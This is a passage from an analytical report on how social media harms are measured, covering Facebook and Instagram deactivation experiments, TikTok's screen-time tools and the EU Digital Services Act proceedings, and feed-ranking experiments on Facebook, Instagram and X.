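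A much larger experiment, which Meta helped to run, began in September 2020, the month of the Project Mercury document. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all US adults. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

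This design partly addresses Meta's complaint about Project Mercury. Everyone in the experiment left the platform for a while and knew the study was about leaving, so expectations should have differed less between the groups. Allcott and colleagues say they still cannot rule out that expectations had some influence on the results.

| Experiment | People asked to leave | Time away | Improvement in well-being or emotional state |
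|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mercury pilot, Facebook | Not given | 1 week | Reported, but without a size |
| Allcott and co-authors (2020), Facebook | 580 | 4 weeks | About 0.09 SD |
| Later experiment, Facebook | About 5,400 | 6 weeks, against 1 for the control group | 0.060 SD |
| Later experiment, Instagram | About 4,200 | 6 weeks, against 1 for the control group | 0.041 SD |

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook improved it by about 22% as much, and leaving Instagram by about 15% as much.

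The Instagram result is also less certain. The researchers had planned to examine 61 outcomes, most of them political, and when a study tests that many, a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the Facebook effect remained significant and the Instagram effect did not. The largest effect, 0.111 SD, was among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but it deserves a separate study because the researchers had not planned that comparison and the differences between the age and gender groups fell just short of significance.

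The averages could understate the harm for several reasons. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and others. If those apps do about as much harm as Instagram, the comparison would show little difference. One person leaving also doesn't change their friends' habits, so the result might be different if a whole school left together. Nobody in the sample was under 18, although the lawsuits centre on teenagers.

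The experiments may overstate the benefit of leaving. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, and those willing to leave for money may not be typical. The weeks before an election are also unusually stressful, although the researchers did not find that politically engaged people benefited significantly more from leaving. On balance, the experiments support the direction of Project Mercury's result but make a large average effect on adults unlikely.

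Allcott and colleagues say that Meta did not pay the academics it worked with on the study, that the academics had final authority over the analysis and text, and that Meta could not block publication. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* quotes Michael Wagner, the professor appointed to observe the collaboration, who thought that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, but called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. The academics published the results on emotional state in April 2025, more than four years after the experiment. Meta had no such agreement for Project Mercury, whose findings became public only because the districts obtained them in their lawsuit.

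### Hiding the like count

A company can learn which feature to change by testing individual features, but not from even a perfect deactivation study, because leaving an app removes everything in it at once. In 2019 Instagram began hiding the number of likes on other people's posts, first for users in Canada and then for users in several more countries. Users could still see the like counts on their own posts. Instagram hoped that people, particularly the young, would compare themselves with others less if they could not see everyone else's like counts.

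The company called this Project Daisy. The Shorenstein Center's discussion paper *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) draws on the Facebook Papers, which contain 19 internal studies of the company's effects on health. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported on those studies in 2021, found that hiding likes had not changed overall measures of well-being. Executives still told Mark Zuckerberg that the press and parents would take the feature's launch as a sign that Facebook cared about its users. In May 2021 the company let all Instagram and Facebook users hide like counts, but left them visible by default.

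The decision was defensible on that evidence, because the tests had shown no general benefit and some people liked having the counts. But a test with too few people could easily miss a small benefit. As a rule of thumb, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the number of people in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the effect size (in SD). Leaving Instagram altogether improved people's emotional state by 0.041 SD. If hiding likes did a quarter as much, or about 0.01 SD, Instagram would need survey answers from around 160,000 people in each group. Questions about social comparison, which the change was meant to reduce, might also have detected a benefit that a general measure of well-being missed.

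Whoever sets the default can also decide the matter without further evidence. Because hiding like counts was optional, a fourteen-year-old who worried about likes had to find the setting and choose to hide them. In August 2026 the New Mexico judge reversed the default for users under 18 in that state and required a parent's permission to show the counts again. He reasoned that like counts can give adolescents a harmful focus, and that hiding them leaves the posts unchanged.

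### Views that break the rules and people who feel harmed

Most of this research stayed inside the company, but Meta regularly published one measure of harm. Its Community Standards Enforcement Reports give the prevalence of several kinds of forbidden content, which is the estimated share of all views that go to posts breaking Meta's rules. The judge in New Mexico found that the reports did not adequately inform the public about the risks to young users. They were also hard to find, since users had to open the app's menu, then the help page, then the community guidelines, and sign-up included no link to them.

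Nathaniel Lubin, a co-author of *Accountability Infrastructure*, testified that the reports assess Meta's compliance with its own ability to detect problems, rather than how common those problems are. This is a little unfair as a description of prevalence, which Meta estimates by having reviewers check a sample of views, including views of posts that its software missed. His broader point is sound, because prevalence doesn't measure what a parent would want to know.

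Suppose teenagers see an average of 3,500 posts a week, and 0.05% of those views are of self-harm posts that break the rules. That is an average of 1.75 such views per teenager per week. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little we can learn about people from the percentage alone.

| How the harmful views are distributed | Prevalence | Teenagers who see at least one in a week |
|---|---|---|
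| At random across all teenagers | 0.05% | 83% |
| Entirely among one teenager in twenty, at 35 views each | 0.05% | 5% |

Most people would consider the second case far more worrying for the teenagers, and a recommender system that learns from what each user watches could well produce something like it. Yet the published prevalence is the same in both cases. A company can also lower prevalence by raising engagement, without making anyone better off. If these teenagers start watching twice as many videos and the number of harmful views stays the same, prevalence falls to 0.025%.

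Instagram's researchers had another measure that avoids this problem because it counts people. Instagram's *Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) Survey* (2024), a slide deck made public as a court exhibit, gives the results of a survey from summer 2021. The survey is associated with Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who advised Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021 and later presented its findings to the US Senate. Researchers listed 22 kinds of bad experience and asked each respondent about five of them, chosen at random. Respondents said whether each had happened to them in the last seven days, before that, or never.

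In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had had at least one of the five experiences they were asked about. The share was 54.1% at ages 13 to 15 and 57.3% at 16 and 17, but only 31.2% among people aged 45 and over. Among those aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, compared with 14.6% of boys. Boys of that age were more likely than girls to have been bullied (14.4% compared with 8.6%).

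The 51.6% figure would have been higher if everyone had answered all 22 questions, but the list also included seeing too many advertisements and having the app crash, which pose little threat to health. The results for single issues are more useful.

Much of the gap between the survey and the enforcement reports comes from their different definitions of harm. A holiday photograph that makes a girl feel ugly breaks no rule, so it adds nothing to prevalence however many girls feel that way. A count of views in the feed would also miss direct messages and chats, where 68.6% of people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week said it had happened. According to the slide deck, the reason for the new survey was that an older one focused on experiences that broke Instagram's policies, while users also had bad experiences for other reasons.

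Surveys also have faults. Someone who believes a false post will not report having seen misinformation, and a teenager who has slept badly for two years may not connect it with the app. About a third of respondents dropped out before the last question. People also define words like "bullying" differently, so a rise in reports could mean more bullying or less tolerance of it. Prevalence is a better measure for illegal images, which are harmful whether or not the viewer minds, while the survey is better suited to structural harm.

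### Results that nobody had to publish or act on

Meta could choose which of its results to publish, and it had reasons to be cautious. Researchers began a study of 4,000 American teenagers in 2023 only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute about it. One person objected to giving the study a catchy acronym because that would make it sound more interesting if it leaked. Meta's research produced much of the evidence that the school districts now use against it, and a competitor that never asked its users how they felt would have much less to disclose. A law that only required companies to publish their research would strengthen the incentive to avoid it, since the easiest way to comply would be to do none. The law would also have to require companies to do the measurement.

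The 2021 survey was technically close to a working accountability metric. Instagram intended to track its progress every half-year. The survey compared people who had received that half-year's changes from the teams working on users' problems with a holdout group who had not. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. People who received the changes were less likely to have seen disturbing violence and had less trouble posting, but they were more worried about their data. The survey found no significant difference on the other issues it compared.

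A survey that can show whether six months of work improved or worsened users' experience could in principle help decide which changes to keep. Instagram's plan for the results included a stage called "socialization", in which the researcher would present them to the relevant teams in small meetings. The plan set no level of harm at which a team would have to change anything.

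## TikTok's screen-time tools and the European case against its design

Instagram's survey plan had no threshold that would force a team to change anything. TikTok did set thresholds for the screen-time tools it offered teenagers, but they limited how much the tools could reduce use. According to documents quoted in a state lawsuit, its best-known tool cut teenagers' average use by about a minute and a half a day. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's time-management tools do not work well enough and that the company needs to change the app's basic design.

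The best-known tool is a daily limit of 60 minutes, which TikTok switched on by default in 2023. Users under 18 who reach the limit have to enter a passcode to keep watching, which KEYT, an American television station, describes as an active decision to extend their time. Parents can set a different limit, from 40 minutes to two hours. Because the passcode prompts users but doesn't stop them from continuing, some states accused TikTok of misleading users by calling the tool a limit, The Washington Times (2024) reports.

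### A minute and a half

Thirteen states and the District of Columbia sued TikTok on 8 October 2024. Kentucky's complaint quoted internal TikTok documents in passages that were redacted from the public version. Kentucky Public Radio obtained the redacted passages and reported on them with NPR. According to NPR's account (OPB, *States probed TikTok for years*, 2024), TikTok tested its screen-time prompt and found that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

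That is a fall of 1.4%. If every teenager had stopped at the prompt, the average would have dropped by at least 48.5 minutes, to 60 minutes or less. The actual drop was about 3% of that 48.5-minute minimum.

ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that TikTok chose three measures of success for the prompt, none of which was a cut in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. Kentucky alleges that after the test the company made no attempt to make the prompt more effective.

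*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compares American court documents with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok file in the EU, cites a much higher estimate. An expert witness for the plaintiffs estimated that TikTok's screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. The higher and lower estimates may come from tests of different tools or different groups of teenagers. Even a 15-minute cut would leave the average teenager in Kentucky's figures on the app for more than an hour and a half a day.

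TikTok denied the states' allegations, calling many of them "inaccurate and misleading" in a statement quoted in Boston.com's *Here's why Attorney General Andrea Campbell is suing TikTok* (2024). A spokesman, Alex Haurek, listed "default screentime limits" among the company's safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Accused by States of Features Addicting, Harming Kids*. The states chose which lines of TikTok's documents to quote, and a fuller record might put some of them in a better light. But if TikTok offers the default limit as evidence that it protects teenagers, that evidence should be judged mainly by the limit's measured effect.

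### A ceiling on success

Chapman and Steinberg quote TikTok's head of research and development as saying the company could "accept a 5% drop in stay time", its term for time spent in the app, from screen-time tools for minors and excessive users. A senior product manager said that leadership wanted staff to check the tools for any "negative impact to guardrail metrics", which included stay time and whether users kept coming back. One employee pointed out that the targeted users also saw advertisements, so the company might lose revenue. The Hawaii Attorney General (2025) alleges more broadly that TikTok strictly limits any change that could reduce stay time, including safety changes.

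For the average teenager in Kentucky's figures, a 5% drop is about five and a half minutes. About a tenth of TikTok's users aged 13 to 17 spend four hours a day on it, and the same drop would cut their use by 12 minutes, to three hours and 48 minutes. The 5% and 10% thresholds may apply to different stages of the work, since Chapman and Steinberg describe 5% as the initial requirement. The prompt's measured effect was well below both thresholds.

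Guardrails normally protect something other than the team's own target, but TikTok's protected time on the app, which the tool was supposed to reduce. Facebook had created the same conflict when it made fixes to its feed conditional on "meaningful social interactions". Under its thresholds, TikTok would have reconsidered the design after a large fall in use, but not after a negligible one. A target meant to protect teenagers would also have needed a minimum reduction, for example a rule that TikTok must replace the prompt if it cut average use by less than ten minutes.

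The employee's comment was about advertising revenue, and a company worried about teenagers switching apps would have measured that instead of capping the tool's effect. Such a worry could be reasonable, since teenagers who leave TikTok at the prompt may open YouTube, much as the adults paid to cut their use of Facebook and Instagram turned to other apps.

### Optional tools and changed defaults

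TikTok and Meta have offered many other tools, most of which are off by default. Chapman and Steinberg collected the companies' own figures on how many people use them. TikTok's figures cover January 2024 to January 2025.

| Tool | How it is activated | Share of users who have it on |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily limit reminder | On by default | 77–91% |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | User turns it on | 1.4–1.5% |
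| TikTok sleep reminders | User turns it on | 0.7–1.8% |
| Instagram "Take a Break" | User turns it on | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram parental supervision | Family opts in | 0.38% of young users in the US |

Between 20% and 59% of TikTok's users, depending on the survey, said they wanted more screen-time tools, so low demand does not fully explain why so few people used the existing ones. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to adjust the settings. Before launching "Take a Break", Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it.

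The optional tools can hardly affect average use because so few people turn them on. If 1.5% of users turn on screen-time breaks, each of those users would have to cut their use by 100 minutes a day to lower the average by even the minute and a half that Kentucky reports for the 60-minute prompt.

Turning a tool on by default largely solves the problem of adoption, but the 60-minute prompt still had little effect because it let teenagers decide whether to keep watching. TikTok's staff knew why this was a problem. An internal document on screen-time tools, quoted by the Kentucky Attorney General (2024), states that "minors do not have executive function to control their screen time". Executive function is the ability to plan and resist impulses. A fourteen-year-old who has just watched an hour of videos chosen to hold her attention is poorly placed to judge whether to watch more.

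The prompt also left TikTok's ranking objective alone. Kentucky's complaint includes a rough version of the formula from an internal document that the New York Times obtained in 2021:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

This is a weighted sum like X's, where V stands for the weights and E(playtime) for the expected viewing time. Nothing in this version lowers a video's score after an hour of viewing or at one in the morning. The app fetches videos in groups of eight, and each group draws on the user's reactions to earlier ones. A teenager who enters the passcode therefore returns to a feed ranked by the same score.

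Some tools, such as the "not interested" button, do let users influence the ranking. But according to *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs*, computer scientists at Northwestern University found that the feed gradually went back to what it had been showing unless users kept giving the same feedback.

In 2023, TikTok also changed a product default by restricting push notifications after 9 p.m. for users aged 13 to 15 and after 10 p.m. for those aged 16 and 17. Like the 60-minute prompt, this design limit leaves the ranking objective unchanged, but it requires no decision from the teenager and could have a larger effect on sleep. TikTok apparently tested how the restrictions affected its business metrics, but neither the court documents nor its EU reports give the results.

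### The Commission's case

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommender systems, and to take effective measures against them. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under this law on 19 February 2024. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. Infinite scroll means the feed never ends, and autoplay starts each video without the user choosing it.

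The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. It said constant new content could put people into "autopilot mode" and lead to compulsive use. It also said TikTok had disregarded important signs of such use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

The Commission criticised the existing tools for much the same reasons that TikTok's own data suggest. It said the time-management tools are easy to dismiss and add little friction, while parental controls require time and skill from parents. It said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system.

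These changes would go much further than another prompt. If the feed stopped after a certain number of videos, every user would reach the stopping point without having to find a setting. But neither a stopping point nor a compulsory break would change how TikTok scores videos. Of the Commission's examples, only adapting the recommender system might do that. The Commission also gave no figure for how much less teenagers should use the app at night, or for what would make a break "effective", so TikTok could introduce a new break screen and argue for years about whether it was enough.

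### TikTok's answer

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. TikTok told Euronews (2026) that experts had no single approach to screen time that suited everyone, so it offered many tools to help people make their own decisions. Besides the time limits, it mentioned "sleep hours", which prompt people to close the app at night, and "well-being missions", which award badges to those who keep to their limits. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, the company also cited a 2025 UNICEF study that found no clear evidence that screen time directly harms children's mental health.

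Some evidence supports the scientific part of this defence. The experiments in which adults left Facebook and Instagram found only small average effects on their emotional state, and Heise's *Doomscrolling and risk of addiction* notes that neither scientists nor Europe's highest courts have settled when use of an app becomes addictive. However, the Digital Services Act requires companies to deal with potential risks even when their extent is uncertain. The UNICEF finding is also about mental health, so it doesn't cover other harms, such as the sleep a teenager loses by watching videos at 2 a.m.

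The argument about choice is weaker, at least for minors. TikTok staff had written that minors could not control their screen time. If the aim is to help people carry out their own decisions, the tools should work for those who want to cut down. In one internal study of people who had stopped using TikTok, half cited time management as an issue. The Commission's case against the tools seems stronger than its broader claims about autopilot and addiction, because it does not depend on an unsettled definition.

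### From February to December 2026

The February findings were preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission can impose a fine only if it confirms its findings. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the press release reprinted by IT-Online. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, according to Stokel-Walker, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

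The Commission has since made further findings against TikTok and a parallel one against Meta.

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | TikTok | Commission opens proceedings |
| October 2025 | TikTok | Preliminary findings on researchers' access to public data |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Binding commitments close the part on advertising transparency |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings on addictive design |
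| July 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings on the protection of minors |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary findings on addictive design |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings on "rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

By early December 2026, nearly three years after opening its case against TikTok, the Commission had not announced a final decision, a fine or binding commitments on addictive design. TikTok still had no confirmed obligation to change infinite scroll or autoplay.

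The finding against Meta concerns Facebook and Instagram (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and the fine could reach $12 billion. If the Commission requires similar changes from TikTok and Meta, neither can object that the other keeps the more compelling design.

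In July the Commission also objected to TikTok's settings for minors' accounts. It wants TikTok to change the defaults so that only people a minor has accepted can see the minor's posts, and to stop recommending those posts in the For You feed. Compliance with a specified default is much easier to check than compliance with a requirement for "effective" breaks.

The November findings address the ranking most directly. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more users interact with one kind of video, the more similar videos TikTok recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its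 Rabbit Holes?*, points out that repeated exposure can do harm even when every video follows TikTok's rules. Removing individual videos would not prevent this structural harm.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues that the EU should now set binding design rules instead of relying on quick fixes. The EU is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which Isola says may require companies to give consumers effective controls to disable features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. If those features stay on until someone disables them, the new controls could fail as TikTok's sleep reminders did. Requiring the features to be off by default, at least for minors, would avoid that problem.

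In a separate American case, a judge in Massachusetts ruled in May 2026 that federal immunity for publishers of other people's content does not protect TikTok from the state's claims about addictive design (Bloomberg Government, *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts' Addiction Claims*, 2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not require TikTok to change the app.

### What would have shown early that the prompt did little

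Comparing daily minutes of use between teenagers who had the prompt and those who did not was enough to show that the prompt did little. If Kentucky's account is right, TikTok had this result and did not act on it.

TikTok could have found out even sooner by recording what teenagers did in the few minutes after the prompt appeared. If, hypothetically, 950 out of 1,000 had entered the passcode and kept watching, the company would have known within a day that the prompt was not stopping them. It already collected similar data on its "take a break" videos. In an undated internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of them, which TikTok's researchers attributed to the "very low friction" of skipping them.

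Average minutes also show little about when teenagers use the app. A teenager who watches for two hours after school and one who watches from midnight until two have the same total, but the second is probably losing sleep. TikTok's internal studies found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. A test that tracked these shares would have shown whether the prompt reduced the use most likely to displace sleep. Total minutes would still be useful for checking whether teenagers had merely moved their viewing to the early evening.

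Counting how many people have a tool switched on would have been misleading, because by that measure the daily limit, at up to 91%, would have looked very successful. Isola criticises TikTok's EU risk report for measuring its user tools by adoption instead of effect. For example, TikTok reported that about 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered out keywords or hashtags. That is at most 1.3% of its active users there, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) puts at more than 200 million, and the figure doesn't show whether the filters improved what those people saw.

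TikTok has been willing to run long comparisons. Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026), summarising an investigation by Olivia Carville of Bloomberg Businessweek, describes a change to the algorithm meant to break up streams of similar videos. TikTok withheld the change from about 10% of its American users, roughly 15 million people, to measure how many daily users it lost because of the safeguard. In March 2023, an internal review of one 16-year-old's account found that the protections had deliberately not been applied to him, and recommended shrinking the excluded group to below 1%.

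This holdout group was far larger than such a comparison needs. Even 1% would have been about 1.5 million people, and groups of around 160,000 are usually enough to detect an effect as small as 0.01 standard deviations. With a much smaller holdout group, TikTok could have compared night-time use and surveyed both groups about their sleep. It would then have learned what the safeguard did for users as well as what it cost the company.

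## Experiments on the live feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X

Outside researchers have run experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X to find out how a feed affects the people who use it, whereas TikTok used its holdout group to count the daily users it lost. The researchers changed what tens of thousands of consenting adults saw, usually for a week to three months. A harm metric can stop a design change only if the change has observable effects, and these experiments are the best public evidence on whether such changes do. Changes to the ranking clearly altered what people saw and often how long they stayed. Their effects on feelings and opinions were smaller, and several experiments detected none.

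In the best-known early experiment, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of almost 690,000 users for a week in January 2012. Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, published the results in 2014 with the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, by about one word in a thousand. The largest effects were around 0.02 standard deviations, too small to detect without a very large sample. The experiment caused an outcry because Facebook had relied on its general data policy instead of asking these users for specific consent. Academics who have experimented on feeds since then have generally recruited volunteers, which is fairer to participants, but volunteers may not be typical users.

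### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Meta gave academics far more access for the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December. The other volunteers kept the usual ranking. Around 40,000 people took part, according to *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

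People spent less time on the platform when their feed was chronological. Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time there each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the ranked group (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Some news reports said that time had halved, apparently because they compared 37 with 73 directly. Tech Policy Press reports that participants with the chronological feed also moved to other apps, spending an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the three months, or about five minutes a day in total.

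On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% fewer uncivil posts but 68.8% more posts from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6% of the feed. Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in their political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party).

Two companion experiments on Facebook also left attitudes unchanged. In one, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that the cut also reduced uncivil posts and posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation, but had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the team had chosen in advance.

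In the other experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, and time on the platform by only about 5%. Facebook's staff had proposed limits on some reshares in 2019, and these figures suggest that even a drastic version would have only slightly reduced the time users spent on the platform. But reshares also carried much of the reliable news, and the participants who lost them knew less about current events.

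Meta and some newspapers presented the results of the election experiments as evidence that ranking algorithms do not harm democracy, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study*. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, were more careful, saying that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change attitudes but that they did not know why. The change might have been too short or come too late, after people had used these platforms for years.

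### Emergency measures during the experiment

The feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison was also not Facebook's normal one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in this period.

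Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed if they had compared the chronological feed with another ranking system. This caveat addresses the objection in principle, but readers could not have known that the ranking had changed during the experiment.

By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could explain up to about half of the gap in untrustworthy content between the ranked and chronological feeds. Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. Without the measures, it would still have been about 22% lower. This assumes that the measures reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, which favors the critics because most of the measures came after election day. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

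The effect on the political findings is harder to work out. The control group's feed was cleaner than usual, so the experiment may have understated any benefit of leaving the ordinary feed.

If Bagchi and colleagues are right about the cause, Facebook's emergency changes to its ranking reduced the share of news from untrustworthy sources by about a quarter within weeks. That share rose again after 8 March 2021. Some employees have said that the company withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. An outside team could see both changes in the data but could not make Meta keep the measures.

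### What ranking adds to a Twitter timeline

A feed may be full of angry posts because the ranking algorithm promotes them or because the user follows angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, separated these causes by comparing two timelines for the same person. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

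| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

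The ranking showed people considerably angrier tweets than a chronological timeline of the accounts they chose to follow would have. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked one. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, so a feed built on what people say they want could be calmer and also more one-sided. The researchers largely avoided this problem when they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one.

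The study measured reactions to single tweets seconds after people had read them, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is unlike normal scrolling. The table is strong evidence of what Twitter's ranking selected, but only weak evidence of a lasting effect on readers.

### Re-ranking X without its help

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed what people saw on X as they used it. The final version appeared in *Science* in November 2025. X did not cooperate, so the researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to their server. A language model on the server picked out political posts and checked them for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the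 other party. A post with at least four of the eight counted as polarizing. The server then reordered the feed and sent it back, with a delay of about three seconds when the user first opened it.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers changed the feeds on the last seven. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a test that moved polarizing posts down the feed and 529 were in a test that added more of them. Each test had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

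Participants who saw fewer polarizing posts ended the week feeling 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues note that American attitudes towards the other party have historically taken about three years to change by that much. This comparison overstates the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero, and the researchers measured it only one day after the experiment ended. The matching result in the other direction makes chance a less likely explanation. Participants are also unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X.

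In short surveys placed in the feed, people who saw fewer polarizing posts also rated their anger 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness almost 4 points lower. When the researchers asked again after the experiment, they found no significant difference.

The Facebook experiments had changed the feed broadly, adding some kinds of bad material while removing others. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of one specific kind, which may be why they found an effect on polarization within a week, whereas Guess and colleagues found none in three months. But this method is closer to content moderation than to a design restraint, and a platform that adopted it would have to defend the language model's definition of hostility.

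### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking as a whole. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X let users choose between the two feeds, and 24% of the participants had been using the chronological one beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

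| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
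| Low well-being | +0.03 SD (not significant) | +0.01 SD (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The second comparison included about 3,760 people and the first only about 1,200, so a lack of participants can't explain the second result.

The researchers attribute this to the algorithm changing whom people followed. It showed users more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations, and those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so much of what the algorithm had introduced to them stayed in their feeds. This could also explain the result of the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, whose participants had used ranked feeds for years before the experiment removed them.

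The asymmetry could also reflect differences between users. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and perhaps keener to control what they saw, so they may have reacted differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for personality.

People disagree about whether a shift towards conservative opinions is a harm, so platforms are unlikely to win agreement on a metric that counts it as one. The asymmetry matters beyond political opinions because other effects of a feed could also outlast the change that caused them. If a ranking change leads teenagers to follow dozens of dieting accounts, reversing it six months later will leave those accounts in their feeds. It would be better to find the harm in a test before release. The results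 also suggest that a test that removes an old feature can miss effects the feature has already had.

### What a cleaner feed costs the company

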